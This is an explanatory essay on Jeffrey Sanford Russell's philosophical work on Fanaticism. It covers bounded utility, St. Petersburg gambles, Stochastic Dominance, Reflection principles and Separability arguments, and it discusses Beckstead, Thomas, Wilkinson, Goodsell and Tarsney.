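# Jeffrey Sanford Russell on bounded utility, risk aversion and avoiding fanaticism

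## What fanaticism is and the main ways to reject it

In decision theory and ethics, Fanaticism is the thesis that a chance of an enormous good can be better than a smaller good for certain, however tiny the chance and however large the smaller good. The issue comes up whenever someone compares a reliable benefit with a very unlikely but vastly greater one. For example, a donor might choose between preventing thousands of cases of malaria and very slightly lowering the risk of human extinction. Jeffrey Sanford Russell, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, has examined the main arguments for the thesis and the main ways to reject it, and thinks every consistent position is strange.

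Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, starts with an example. Kayla has a cough that is very probably an allergy but could be COVID-19. She stays home from her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there. This deeply disappoints her mother and almost certainly protects no one. Kayla's choice still seems right, because infecting her grandfather would be so much worse than upsetting her mother.

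Russell compares this with an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2003. An existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, would forfeit a future in which people settle the stars. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, as Russell reports it, cutting the probability of such a catastrophe by one in a million million million million would be better than directly saving a hundred thousand lives. Bostrom's figures support this. He put the loss from delayed settlement at more than ten trillion possible lives per second, and judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On those figures, the tiny cut in risk is worth about 300,000 lives on average. But someone who chose it over saving a hundred thousand lives would almost certainly achieve nothing.

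Kayla and Bostrom reason in the same way, and most people accept the reasoning in her case. Fanaticism is the view that this reasoning works no matter how small the probability is. More precisely, it says that for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite good y large enough that a chance p of y is better than x for certain. The prize y may depend on how small p is, so Fanaticism does not imply that Bostrom's future, or any other particular prize, is big enough for a given gamble. Fanaticism is also distinct from Pascal's wager, because it concerns only finite goods, while the wager offers an infinite reward.

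Kayla is avoiding a loss, so her case involves the counterpart of Fanaticism for losses. Negative Fanaticism is the thesis that for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, some finite loss y is bad enough that a probability p of y is worse than x for certain. Russell finds it natural to hold both theses or neither, though one could consistently hold only one, because value could be bounded above but not below.

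Three of Russell's papers are relevant here, and they address different questions. The 2023 paper is about which prospects are better than others. A prospect is a risky option, modelled as a function that gives an outcome for each possible state of the world. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Yoaav Isaacs 2020, published in a journal in 2021) is instead about which preferences a person can rationally have. Russell thinks the arguments about preference adapt easily to goodness, but their conclusions can be harder to accept when they concern goodness. Nobody need object if Kayla's appetite for money levels off at some point, but a limit on how good the world can get is a much bigger claim. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) consider worlds with infinitely many people and derive a conflict that also affects risk-averse theories and many theories that discount small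 probabilities.

### Expected value and the St. Petersburg gamble

The best-known argument for Fanaticism uses expected value. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives, and otherwise none, has the same expected value as saving five for sure, if each life counts equally. Suppose that higher expected value always makes a prospect better, and that value has no upper limit. Then for any sure good x and any positive probability p, there is a prize y more than 1/p times as valuable as x. Since p times the value of y exceeds the value of x, Fanaticism follows. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call this thesis "recklessness" in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They add the converse, so that for anyone who ranks prospects by expected value, recklessness holds exactly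 when value is unbounded above.

The same two assumptions give rise to an older puzzle. In the St. Petersburg gamble, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip pays $2, heads on the second pays $4, heads on the third $8, and so on, with 2ⁿ dollars for a first heads on flip n. The chance of stopping at flip n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize contributes exactly one dollar to the expected value:

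½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit, yet the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that every possible prize is finite.

Russell and Isaacs reach the same conclusion without using an infinite sum. If the game is called off when heads has not appeared by flip n, the shortened gamble is worth n dollars to someone who values money linearly. The full gamble never pays less than the shortened one and might pay more, so it is worth more than n dollars for every n, and therefore more than anything it could pay. Russell and Isaacs call a prospect like this improper, and they argue that people who value such gambles this way can end up making choices that are sure to lose. Giving up expected value is not enough to rule out improper prospects, because fanaticism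 by itself implies that there is a series of prizes that improve fast enough to build one.

Two ways to reject Fanaticism go back to the original correspondence about this game. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the puzzle in 1713, suggested a year later that one should treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer proposed that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than ten million. Cramer also saw that the original game has only finite value if extra money always brings some benefit, but less and less of it. This milder assumption is not enough, because if the benefit has no upper limit, one can raise the prizes until the nth is worth 2ⁿ units of benefit, which makes the game's value infinite again.

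### Value, risk and the exits

On Russell's analysis, fanaticism combines a claim about value, that some things are immensely good, with a claim about risk, that an absurdly small chance of such a thing can be worth a large sacrifice. A person can reject fanaticism by rejecting either claim.

Rejecting the thought about value means holding that goodness has an upper limit. Economists often come close to this when they discount the future exponentially. If each generation counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, even an endless line of equally large and happy generations adds up to a finite total. Abandoning utilitarianism does not by itself impose such a limit. As Beckstead and Thomas note, a theory can give priority to the badly off, or weight to equality, and still set no limit on how good things can get. They also find a lower limit on value less plausible than an upper one, since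 further years of misery do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

Rejecting the thought about risk allows value to be unlimited and leaves more options. One is bounded utility. A person who takes this option grants that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, but compares gambles by a separate scale, utility, which flattens out as value rises and never passes some ceiling. The best prospect is the one with the highest expected utility. A second option is probability discounting, which treats small enough probabilities as zero, or as smaller than they are. A third is to weight outcomes by an attitude to risk, as the philosopher Lara Buchak does in her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, so that a gamble's worse outcomes count for more than their probabilities alone would suggest. A fourth is to leave many gambles unranked against the safe alternative, so that they are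 neither better, worse nor equally good. Christian Tarsney has defended a theory of this kind.

The line between value and risk is less firm than this suggests. Suppose one person thinks that value levels off and ranks prospects by expected value, while another thinks that value is unlimited but ranks prospects by expected utility, on a utility scale that levels off in the same way. They will agree about every choice. To say which of them is right, we need a measure of how good things are that does not depend on how people should trade off risks, and not every theory provides one. Russell responds that Fanaticism is a claim about how prospects rank, so we can assess it without deciding which of them is right.

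### The rule Russell holds fixed

However one rejects fanaticism, the resulting theory has to respect some minimal rules about risk. Russell relies throughout on one of these rules, Stochastic Dominance, which has two parts.

Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, illustrates them with gambles for a scooter, in which the player draws one card from a well-shuffled deck.

| Gamble | Diamond | Heart | Club | Spade |
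|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | scooter | scooter | nothing | nothing |
| B | scooter | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| B′ | nothing | nothing | scooter | nothing |

Gamble A turns out at least as well as B whatever the card, and better if it is a heart, so A statewise dominates B and is the better gamble. A does not statewise dominate B′, because B′ turns out better if the card is a club. But B and B′ are stochastically equivalent, since each gives a one-in-four chance of the scooter and otherwise nothing. If stochastically equivalent prospects are equally good, then A is also better than B′. Stochastic Dominance combines these two steps into one principle, that a prospect is better than a rival if it is stochastically equivalent to some prospect that statewise dominates the rival.

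Textbooks usually define stochastic dominance using thresholds. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely as the second to turn out at least that well. The two versions agree for sums of money or numbers of lives. Russell shows that the threshold version gives wrong results when some outcomes are incomparable, and for some infinite values, which is a reason to keep the two-step version in mind.

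Russell defends Stochastic Dominance by arguing separately for each of its ingredients. The first is that stochastically equivalent prospects are equally good. To deny this in cases that depend only on coin flips, one would have to say that it matters morally which coin flips settle the outcome. The second is statewise dominance. Russell argues that we rank prospects in order to steer towards better outcomes, so a ranking that leads away from an option sure to turn out better defeats its purpose. "If dominance reasoning is wrong, then I don't want to be right," he writes. He doesn't rule out giving up Stochastic Dominance, since the paradoxes will force us to give up something plausible, but he thinks other principles are more promising candidates. Many decision theorists who reject expected utility still accept Stochastic Dominance, which is a further reason to keep it.

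Fanatics and their opponents can both accept stochastic dominance, because it doesn't settle their dispute. For example, one option might save ten lives for sure, while another has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some astronomical number. The safe option has the higher chance of saving at least ten, and the long shot has the higher chance of saving more than ten, so neither stochastically dominates the other.

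### The chain of trades

Beckstead and Thomas explain why every way of rejecting Fanaticism has uncomfortable consequences. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the holder will almost certainly die that night.

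Suppose we can save one life for sure, and each trade multiplies the number of lives at stake by ten and the chance of saving them by 0.99. After 500 trades, we have about a 0.7% chance of saving 10⁵⁰⁰ lives. More trades would make the chance as small as we like. If every trade is an improvement, and if betterness is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the last gamble is better than saving one life for sure. The same reasoning works from any starting point, so someone who rejects Fanaticism must either deny transitivity or refuse at least one trade. The philosopher Larry Temkin questions transitivity. Russell assumes it, and Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside the option of denying it, which leaves the option of refusing a trade.

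Someone with bounded utility refuses further trades once the lives on offer are worth more than 99% of the maximum utility, because no prize can then make up for a one percent cut in the chance of getting them. A discounter who ignored every probability below 1% (a far higher cut-off than anyone would propose) would accept 458 trades and refuse the 459th, which would take the chance just below 1%. Risk weighting does not produce a refusal on its own. As Beckstead and Thomas observe, Buchak's theory gives every non-zero probability some positive weight, so a big enough prize still justifies the trade unless utility is also bounded. Those who leave options unranked can stop the chain by saying that some trade is neither an improvement nor a mistake. But then they cannot say that the gamble at the end is worse than the sure life, which is why Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of Fanaticism "half-hearted".

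Even if the devil cuts the chance by only a millionth of one percent each time, anyone who rejects Fanaticism must still refuse a trade somewhere in the longer chain. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) counts refusing such attractive trades among the drawbacks of avoiding Fanaticism, along with letting remote events affect how prospects rank. Wilkinson concludes that Fanaticism is the more plausible view.

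A defender of refusal might reply that the prize is already huge by then, so even a slight loss of probability is serious. Beckstead and Thomas respond by breaking such a trade into smaller changes. For example, the refused trade might replace a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 9.9% chance of saving some vastly larger number. They divide it into a thousand changes. At every stage there is a 9.9% chance that things go well and a 0.1% chance of a partial failure, which at first still saves all 1,000. Each change multiplies the lives saved by ten if things go well, and saves one life fewer if the failure occurs. After a thousand changes, the failure saves nobody, and there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. Anyone who accepts transitivity but denies that this is better than the original gamble must deny that one of the changes was an improvement. They must therefore hold that, at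 that stage, saving ten times as many people does not make up for losing a single life in an event ninety-nine times less likely.

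## Bounded utility and the argument from St. Petersburg gambles

Anyone who rejects Fanaticism has to refuse an attractive trade somewhere. Accepting Fanaticism causes a different problem, which Russell and Isaacs illustrate with a character called Lin. Lin values money linearly, so two dollars are always worth twice as much to her as one. She ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected value. She also prefers any option that statewise dominates the alternative.

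Suppose Lin sees a ticket for the St. Petersburg game on eBay and wonders what to bid. Any finite price is too low, as the shortened versions of the game showed. But something worth more to her than any sum of money, such as a priceless painting, is too high a price, because the ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum. No price lies between these, so the ticket has no fair price. Assigning the ticket an exotic infinite value doesn't help, because anything certain to have that value would still be either better or worse than the ticket.

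Russell and Isaacs don't think this alone makes Lin irrational. It is awkward for theorists who want to give every gamble a value, but she can still compare the ticket with everything else. She runs into more serious problems when she trades.

### The trip to Long Beach

Lin wins the auction and now holds ticket A. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 plus ticket B in exchange for it. Ticket B is for a separate game, played with a different coin, that offers the same chances of the same prizes. The round trip costs $50, so Lin prefers B plus a net $50 to A, and she sets off. When she arrives, she learns that coin B first landed heads on the fourth flip, which makes B worth $16. The swap would now bring her $116, but A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home with A, having spent $50 on the trip.

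Lin would have kept A whatever B had paid, because the payout would have been a finite sum. By following her preferences at each point, she was therefore certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

If Lin foresaw her change of mind, she would not make the trip, but in a variant of the story she loses money even with this foresight. The owner of B will come to her unless she pays $50 to prevent the meeting. If they meet, she will first learn what ticket A pays, and may then swap it for B at a cost of $100. She knows that once she learns A's payout, which will be finite, she will want to swap. But she now prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she pays to prevent the meeting. She could have met the owner, kept A and saved $50, however the coins landed.

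### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to a mismatch between what Lin prefers now and what she would prefer if she learned more. Lin violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which applies to any question that has exactly one true answer and whose possible answers, perhaps infinitely many, each have positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each answer, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better given some answer, it is strictly better overall. Restricted to questions with finitely many answers, the principle is equivalent, on standard background assumptions, to the Sure Thing Principle of Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are a foundation of orthodox decision theory.

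Lin violates the countable version. Given any particular toss on which coin A first lands heads, ticket A is worth some finite sum and she prefers B. Likewise, she prefers A given any particular toss on which coin B first lands heads. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

One could treat this as a counterexample to the countable principle and keep Savage's. Russell and Isaacs disagree, because some of the best arguments for Savage's principle apply just as well to infinite cases. People who violate the countable principle can be led, like Lin, into a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another they could have followed. This objection doesn't depend on how many things they might learn, and questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary, such as what someone will see when they look out of a window.

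Other arguments are about regret and information. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, but Lin can foresee that she will regret setting off. Under ideal conditions, someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by learning more before choosing, but Lin does. At the outset she would rather commit herself to the swap than let the result of B guide her, so she would give something up to avoid learning it. Arntzenius also imagines a friend who shares your beliefs and values and knows something more, but may only tell you what to do. It seems obvious that you should take the friend's advice. A friend who had seen B's result would tell Lin to keep A, whatever the result was, but she would rather not be bound by that advice.

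Russell and Isaacs concede that the parallel is incomplete, because some other arguments for Savage's principle, such as those about what happens in the long run, do not extend so easily. They are also not addressing people, such as Buchak, who already reject Savage's principle.

Several replies try to excuse Lin. One appeals to the "time-slice" view of rationality, on which no norms govern how a person's choices at different times fit together. On this view, Lin at home and Lin on the doorstep are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each act rationally but jointly do badly. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would equally excuse someone who violates Savage's principle, so it gives no reason to accept one principle and reject the other. They also doubt that the argument needs norms across time, since we can ask which plan Lin endorses now.

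Alternatively, Lin could decide on the swap and carry it out whatever she learns, a policy known as resolute choice. Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up, since decision theory would then guide only the initial choice of plan. A forum post, *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, is more favourable to resolute choice. It compares such cases with Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller who gets a lift only if the driver can predict that he will pay afterwards. But the policy is demanding, because if B turns out to pay $2, Lin must give up, for $102, a ticket that she values above any sum of money.

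Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that dominance reasoning can fail in infinite cases. With infinitely many options, each might be sure to turn out worse than some other, and then it seems unfair to blame anyone for choosing one of them. Russell and Isaacs have some sympathy with this argument, but it doesn't help Lin, because no available plan is sure to beat staying at home.

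Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) extend the challenge in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* by describing agents who can be exploited through a series of trades although their preferences show no obvious defect. They conclude that if solutions such as binding oneself in advance fail, then arguments from exploitability are invalid. That would weaken the case for both Savage's principle and the countable one. The case for both would then rest more heavily on the value of information, the argument Russell later emphasised.

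### How Reflection refutes Fanaticism

In his 2023 paper Russell turns from preferences to goodness, and uses a principle called Reflection. It has two versions:

- **Positive Reflection:** if X is at least as good as Y given every possible answer to a question, then X is at least as good as Y overall.
- **Negative Reflection:** if X is not better than Y given any possible answer, then X is not better than Y overall.

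Together with Stochastic Dominance, either version implies that Fanaticism is false. The proof has four steps.

1. Build a series of prizes, starting from a neutral outcome x₁. By Fanaticism, for each xₙ₋₁ there is a prize xₙ so good that a 1/2ⁿ chance of it is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain.
2. Flip coin A until it lands heads, and let prospect X pay xₙ if that happens on flip n. X offers a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ and chances of other good things besides, so it is better than that chance alone, which is already better than xₙ₋₁. This holds for every n, so X is better than every prize it could pay. In other words, it is improper.
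3. Flip a separate coin B in the same way, and let prospect Y pay xₙ₊₁ if the first heads comes on flip n. Y has the same probabilities as X, with every prize moved one place up the series. By Stochastic Dominance, Y is better than X.
4. Now ask when coin B first landed heads. If the answer is flip n, Y is worth exactly xₙ₊₁. X does not depend on coin B, so it is still better than xₙ₊₁. X is therefore better than Y given every possible answer, and by either version of Reflection Y is not better than X overall. That contradicts step 3.

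For Lin, X could be an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket and Y a ticket for a separate game that pays double. Y is clearly better, but whatever it pays, she will wish she had taken X.

Negative Reflection is less secure than Positive Reflection. Suppose that a wilderness hike and a one-person show are incomparable, so that adding a free sticker to one does not make it better than the other. Consider a coin flip that gives the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails. By Stochastic Dominance, it is better than a flip that gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. But it is not better given either heads or tails, so Negative Reflection implies that it is not better overall. Anyone who accepts incomparable outcomes must therefore give up Negative Reflection or Stochastic Dominance. Russell would rather reject incomparability, but his case against Fanaticism doesn't require this, because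 Positive Reflection is consistent with incomparability and is enough for the proof.

Russell's argument for Positive Reflection concerns a choice between two options, Take It and Leave It. A third option is to commit to taking it only if, given how many people the universe contains, taking it is at least as good as leaving it. This option bases the choice on better information, so it should be at least as good as either of the others. But if Positive Reflection fails here, taking it could be at least as good as leaving it given every possible number of people, yet not as good overall. The third option would then be equivalent to taking it, and so not as good as leaving it. Russell finds this absurd. The argument compares options at a single time, so the time-slice reply does not answer it.

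Together with other standard axioms, Positive Reflection leads to maximising expected utility with a bounded utility function. The bound can apply separately to near and distant parts of the world or to the two combined, which matters when distant lives are at stake.

One might resist the argument by denying that anyone ever faces such gambles. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1965 that anyone who offers a St. Petersburg game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, a dissertation with Russell on its committee, replies that payment need not be guaranteed. The chance of being paid can shrink as the prize grows, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

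### Why a numerical ceiling is not required

A bounded utility function is enough to avoid Lin's troubles, but Russell and Isaacs show that it is not necessary. They restate their principle for lotteries with known probabilities and call this version Countable Independence. Suppose each lottery in one list is at least as good as its counterpart in another. Then mixing the first list in fixed proportions gives something at least as good as mixing the second in the same proportions, and strictly better if any lottery with positive weight in the first mixture is strictly better than its counterpart. This rules out improper prospects. An improper prospect that is better than all its outcomes is a mixture of those outcomes and also a mixture of copies of itself. Each copy is better than the corresponding outcome, so the prospect would have to be better than itself.

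Countable Independence in turn implies Limitedness, a limit on how fast prospects can get better or worse. Relative to a baseline, such as staying at home, Y is at least twice as good as X if an even chance of Y or the baseline is at least as good as X. Under Limitedness, there is no infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, or each is at least twice as bad, relative to a fixed baseline.

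This still allows one thing to be infinitely better than another. Maggie, another of their characters, can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She ranks gambles by the probability of the aquarium and considers the probability of the park only to break ties. No assignment of real numbers can represent her preferences. She still satisfies Limitedness, because probabilities cannot exceed one. A 1% chance of the park can double only six times. She can then switch to a small chance of the aquarium, but that can also double only a limited number of times.

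Maggie would give up a certain trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, even one in a trillion. This looks at least as extreme as anything a fanatic would do, because the same prize justifies the sacrifice however small its probability. She is not a fanatic in the defined sense, because no prize would persuade her to give up a certain trip to the aquarium for a long shot. Her preferences also meet all the standards that Lin fails. The argument from St. Petersburg gambles is therefore an objection to an endless series of ever greater goods, not to taking long shots as such.

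In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) characterises the preferences that satisfy Countable Independence. Suppose each outcome is assigned an ordered, possibly infinite sequence of numbers between −1 and 1. To compare two lotteries, we take the expected value of the first number in each, then of the second if they tie, and so on. Preferences that are transitive and rank every pair of lotteries satisfy Countable Independence exactly when they can be represented this way. Someone with such preferences may give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on for ever. They cannot instead give each day's happiness absolute priority over the previous day's for ever, since that would require levels of importance that rise without end.

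Russell and Isaacs's Equivalence Theorem adds two more conditions on preferences. For preferences that meet them, Countable Independence is equivalent to Limitedness plus the ordinary finite independence axiom. It is also equivalent to being able to add new outcomes until every gamble has a fair price, which is what Lin lacked. Russell calls insisting on bounded real numbers "an overreaction". The conclusion that utilities must be bounded real numbers follows only if nothing is infinitely better than anything else, and Russell and Isaacs see little reason beyond mathematical convenience to make this a requirement of rationality.

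### Other arguments about a bound

Russell and Isaacs put so much weight on Lin because they find the usual arguments for bounded utility unconvincing. They say it is far from clear that real people have bounded utilities, and that a theory of rationality should cover possible people too. A bound makes the mathematics easier, but that is no reason to think rationality requires one. They also distrust the intuition that nobody should give up a lot for a tiny chance of a huge reward. In one experiment, people asked about saving 20,000 birds were willing to pay no more than people asked about saving 2,000.

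The philosopher James Joyce offered a more principled argument. He argued that unbounded utility produces gambles of infinite utility, and that infinite utility conflicts with dominance. Russell and Isaacs reject the second step because the conflict arises only if we use a single symbol, ∞, for every infinite value, so that getting an infinite good for certain counts the same as having a chance of it. Maggie does not rank such cases as equal.

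Russell and Isaacs also take seriously two cases against a bound. Vann McGee pointed out that if utility is bounded, you should give up a thousand years of bliss for a Snickers bar today, provided the bliss starts late enough. This assumes that the bar adds the same utility whatever your future holds. A case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne avoids the assumption. Their Methuselah would give up a certain dollar for any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. His preferences seem fine to Russell and Isaacs. Yet they allow an improper gamble on his lifespan, with all of Lin's problems. Replacing real numbers with sequences doesn't help if no finite lifespan is infinitely better to him than a dollar. Similar cases about saving large numbers of people move Russell and Isaacs even more, and they write that they are "not sure what to think."

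Goodsell sharpens McGee's objection. Suppose happy lives add utility only up to a ceiling, and n of them already come very close to it. Compare two gambles, each decided by a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | one happy person exists, and gets an extra chocolate bar | 100n people are born, and all but n die painlessly as babies |
| No Chocolate | one happy person exists | 100n people are born, and all live happily |

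On the bounded view Chocolate is better, because near the upper bound the other 99n lives add less utility than the bar does. Goodsell finds this ridiculous. The case is harder to dismiss than McGee's. The bar appears only in the world with one person, so the argument doesn't assume that it would add the same utility in other worlds. A defender of the bound also can't blame our poor grasp of tiny probabilities, since the odds are even. Raising the bound doesn't avoid the problem, because the same result follows with a larger n.

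Goodsell therefore explores keeping unbounded utility and giving up the Countable Sure Thing Principle. *Decision theory unbound* (2024), a version of which is a chapter of the dissertation, aims to show that unbounded utility is compatible with a desirable decision theory. The theory in that chapter keeps Savage's finite principle, Stochastic Dominance, expected utility for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the assumption that all prospects are comparable. Goodsell proves that these are jointly consistent with unbounded utility, so we can accept it without abandoning the rest of orthodox decision theory.

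The proof does not remove Russell's objection. He already counts keeping the finite principle without Reflection as a consistent option, but he thinks it seems unprincipled because the arguments for the two are so similar. Goodsell acknowledges that the countable principle is extremely tempting, but suggests that its failure may be one more surprise about infinity. Giving it up also creates a problem for gambles with infinitely many outcomes and finite expected utility. For example, a gamble that pays n units of utility with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of exactly 2. Goodsell's axioms do not imply that such gambles should be ranked by expected utility, and the natural argument for doing so would use the principle that Goodsell has dropped.

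*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) adds principles that settle some of the comparisons left open. Shifting or rescaling the utility of every outcome should not change how prospects rank, and reversing the scale should reverse the ranking. Consider a St. Petersburg game that pays −2, 4, −8 and so on with the usual probabilities. Its expected utility is undefined, because the sum −1 + 1 − 1 + … does not converge. The principles imply that the game is exactly as good as −1/2 for certain. Suppose it were better than −1/2. Multiplying every prize by −2 reverses the comparison, so the multiplied game would be worse than 1. But the original game is equivalent to an even chance of −2 or the multiplied game, so it would be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2. This contradicts the supposition, and supposing that the game is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same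 way.

Results like this restore some of the precision that unbounded utility seemed to have lost. But the ordinary St. Petersburg ticket is still better than anything it could pay, so Lin could accept all of Goodsell's axioms and still lose $50 on the trip to Long Beach.

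## Whether distant lives should affect a risky choice

Lin's losses are a drawback of accepting Fanaticism. Rejecting it also has a drawback, according to Beckstead and Thomas, because people in distant galaxies can then affect which of two options is better, even when neither option makes any difference to them.

For simplicity, assume that only the number of happy lives matters and that all of them are equally happy. Suppose we must choose between two bets. Big creates N lives with probability p. Small creates n lives with probability q. N is a trillion times n, and p is a trillion times q, so Big is obviously better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy will contain n lives in exactly the cases where Big would pay off, whichever bet we choose.

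| Prospect | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big | N | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 0 | n | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Big + galaxy | N + n | 0 | 0 |
| Small + galaxy | n | n | 0 |

If we include the distant lives, Big gives a chance p of N + n lives, and Small gives a very slightly higher chance, p + q, of only n. If Big is still better in every case like this, then a large enough prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability, and the chain of trades leads to Fanaticism. Someone who rejects Fanaticism must therefore say that in at least one such case Big is no longer better once we include people the choice cannot affect.

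The principle behind the argument is Separability: adding the same distant prospect, certain or uncertain, to two options never changes which is better. Russell has a shorter proof that it leads to Fanaticism, which does without the chain of trades. For example, compare one life for sure with a 1% chance of 101 lives. Suppose that a distant galaxy will be empty if the gamble pays off. If the gamble fails, the galaxy will contain between 1 and 100 lives, with each number equally likely. The total number of lives then has these probabilities:

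| Total lives | Sure life + galaxy | Gamble + galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble differs from the sure life only in moving a hundredth of a percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best. It therefore stochastically dominates the sure life when we include the galaxy, and by Separability it is also better without the galaxy. For a one-in-a-million chance, a prize of 1,000,001 lives is enough, and the same method gives a large enough prize for any other probability.

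### The conflict with Stochastic Dominance

Russell thinks that this argument must be unsound, because Separability and Stochastic Dominance cannot both be true if only the number of lives matters. An example with three lotteries illustrates the conflict. W is a St. Petersburg game that pays in happy lives instead of dollars. X and Y depend on the same coin flips as W and on one bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives one life fewer than twice what W gives. If it lands tails, their payoffs are swapped.

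| Bonus coin, flip of first heads | H, 1 | H, 2 | H, 3 | … | T, 1 | T, 2 | T, 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | … | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

X has a one-half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7, and so on. W has the same chances of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so W is better than X by Stochastic Dominance, and better than Y for the same reason. If one lottery is nearby and another is in a distant galaxy, Separability implies that W in both places is better than X nearby and W far away, which is better than X nearby and Y far away. W in both places would therefore have to be better than X nearby and Y far away, even though the last two rows of the table show that both combinations produce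 the same number of lives in every state.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved the underlying result in 2009 and concluded that prospects with the same probabilities need not be equally good. Goodsell applied the result to populations in 2021. Russell keeps Stochastic Dominance and concludes that either Separability is false or something matters besides the number of lives.

Beckstead and Thomas say that modest violations of Separability might be acceptable, and that they object to the dramatic ones that come with rejecting Fanaticism. Russell is unsure what distinguishes modest violations from dramatic ones. He grants that their judgments about particular cases might be correct even if the general principle is false, but he thinks we should then trust those judgments much less. If Stochastic Dominance is true and only numbers matter, a choice between W and X can depend on whether a similar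 lottery is taking place in another galaxy.

One could accept only Simple Separability, which covers just those prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. It is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and is enough for the argument, since the galaxy with up to 100 lives has finitely many possible populations. Russell leaves open whether it is true, but he finds it hard to motivate, because the obvious reason to accept it, that things we can't affect are irrelevant to our choices, supports the full principle equally well.

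Russell's argument does not depend on the assumption that only numbers matter. He replaces it with Compensation, the principle that enough improvement in one part of the world can always make up for a loss of value in another. Stochastic Dominance, Simple Separability and Compensation together imply Fanaticism, while Stochastic Dominance, full Separability and Compensation are inconsistent. Stochastic Dominance and full Separability even imply that Fanaticism is false, provided that neither part of the world has more potential for value than the other and that, for any two outcomes in one part, some outcome in that part is at least as good as both.

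### The Indology argument

Wilkinson's argument for Fanaticism starts from a weaker principle, Background Independence. Under this principle, adding the same known distant outcome to two options never changes which is better. The principle comes from population ethics. If the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, then whether to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd. A known background involves no uncertainty, so it cannot be correlated with the options' own risks, unlike the uncertain background in the case of W, X and Y.

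The argument also relies on Tarsney's (2020) proof, in *Exceeding Expectations*, that if one option has a higher expected value than another, enough uncertainty about the rest of the world will make the first stochastically dominant.

Suppose the choice is between one life for sure and a 1% chance of 200 lives. Suppose also that the value of the rest of the world is independent of the gamble and could be anything from terrible to wonderful, with probabilities that change very gradually. For any target total, the sure life makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if the rest of the world falls exactly one life short. The gamble makes the difference if it pays off and the rest of the world falls anywhere from 1 to 200 lives short. That range can be well over a hundred times as likely as falling exactly one short, so the gamble has the better chance of reaching any target, even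 though it pays off only 1% of the time. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the sure life. This works only if there is no limit to how bad the rest of the world could be. If there were a worst case, the sure life would guarantee a total one life better than that, and the gamble would not.

Tarsney also showed that dominance is harder to get when an option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an extreme payoff, and he used this to argue that we may turn down such gambles. Wilkinson's argument requires only that a wide enough background be possible.

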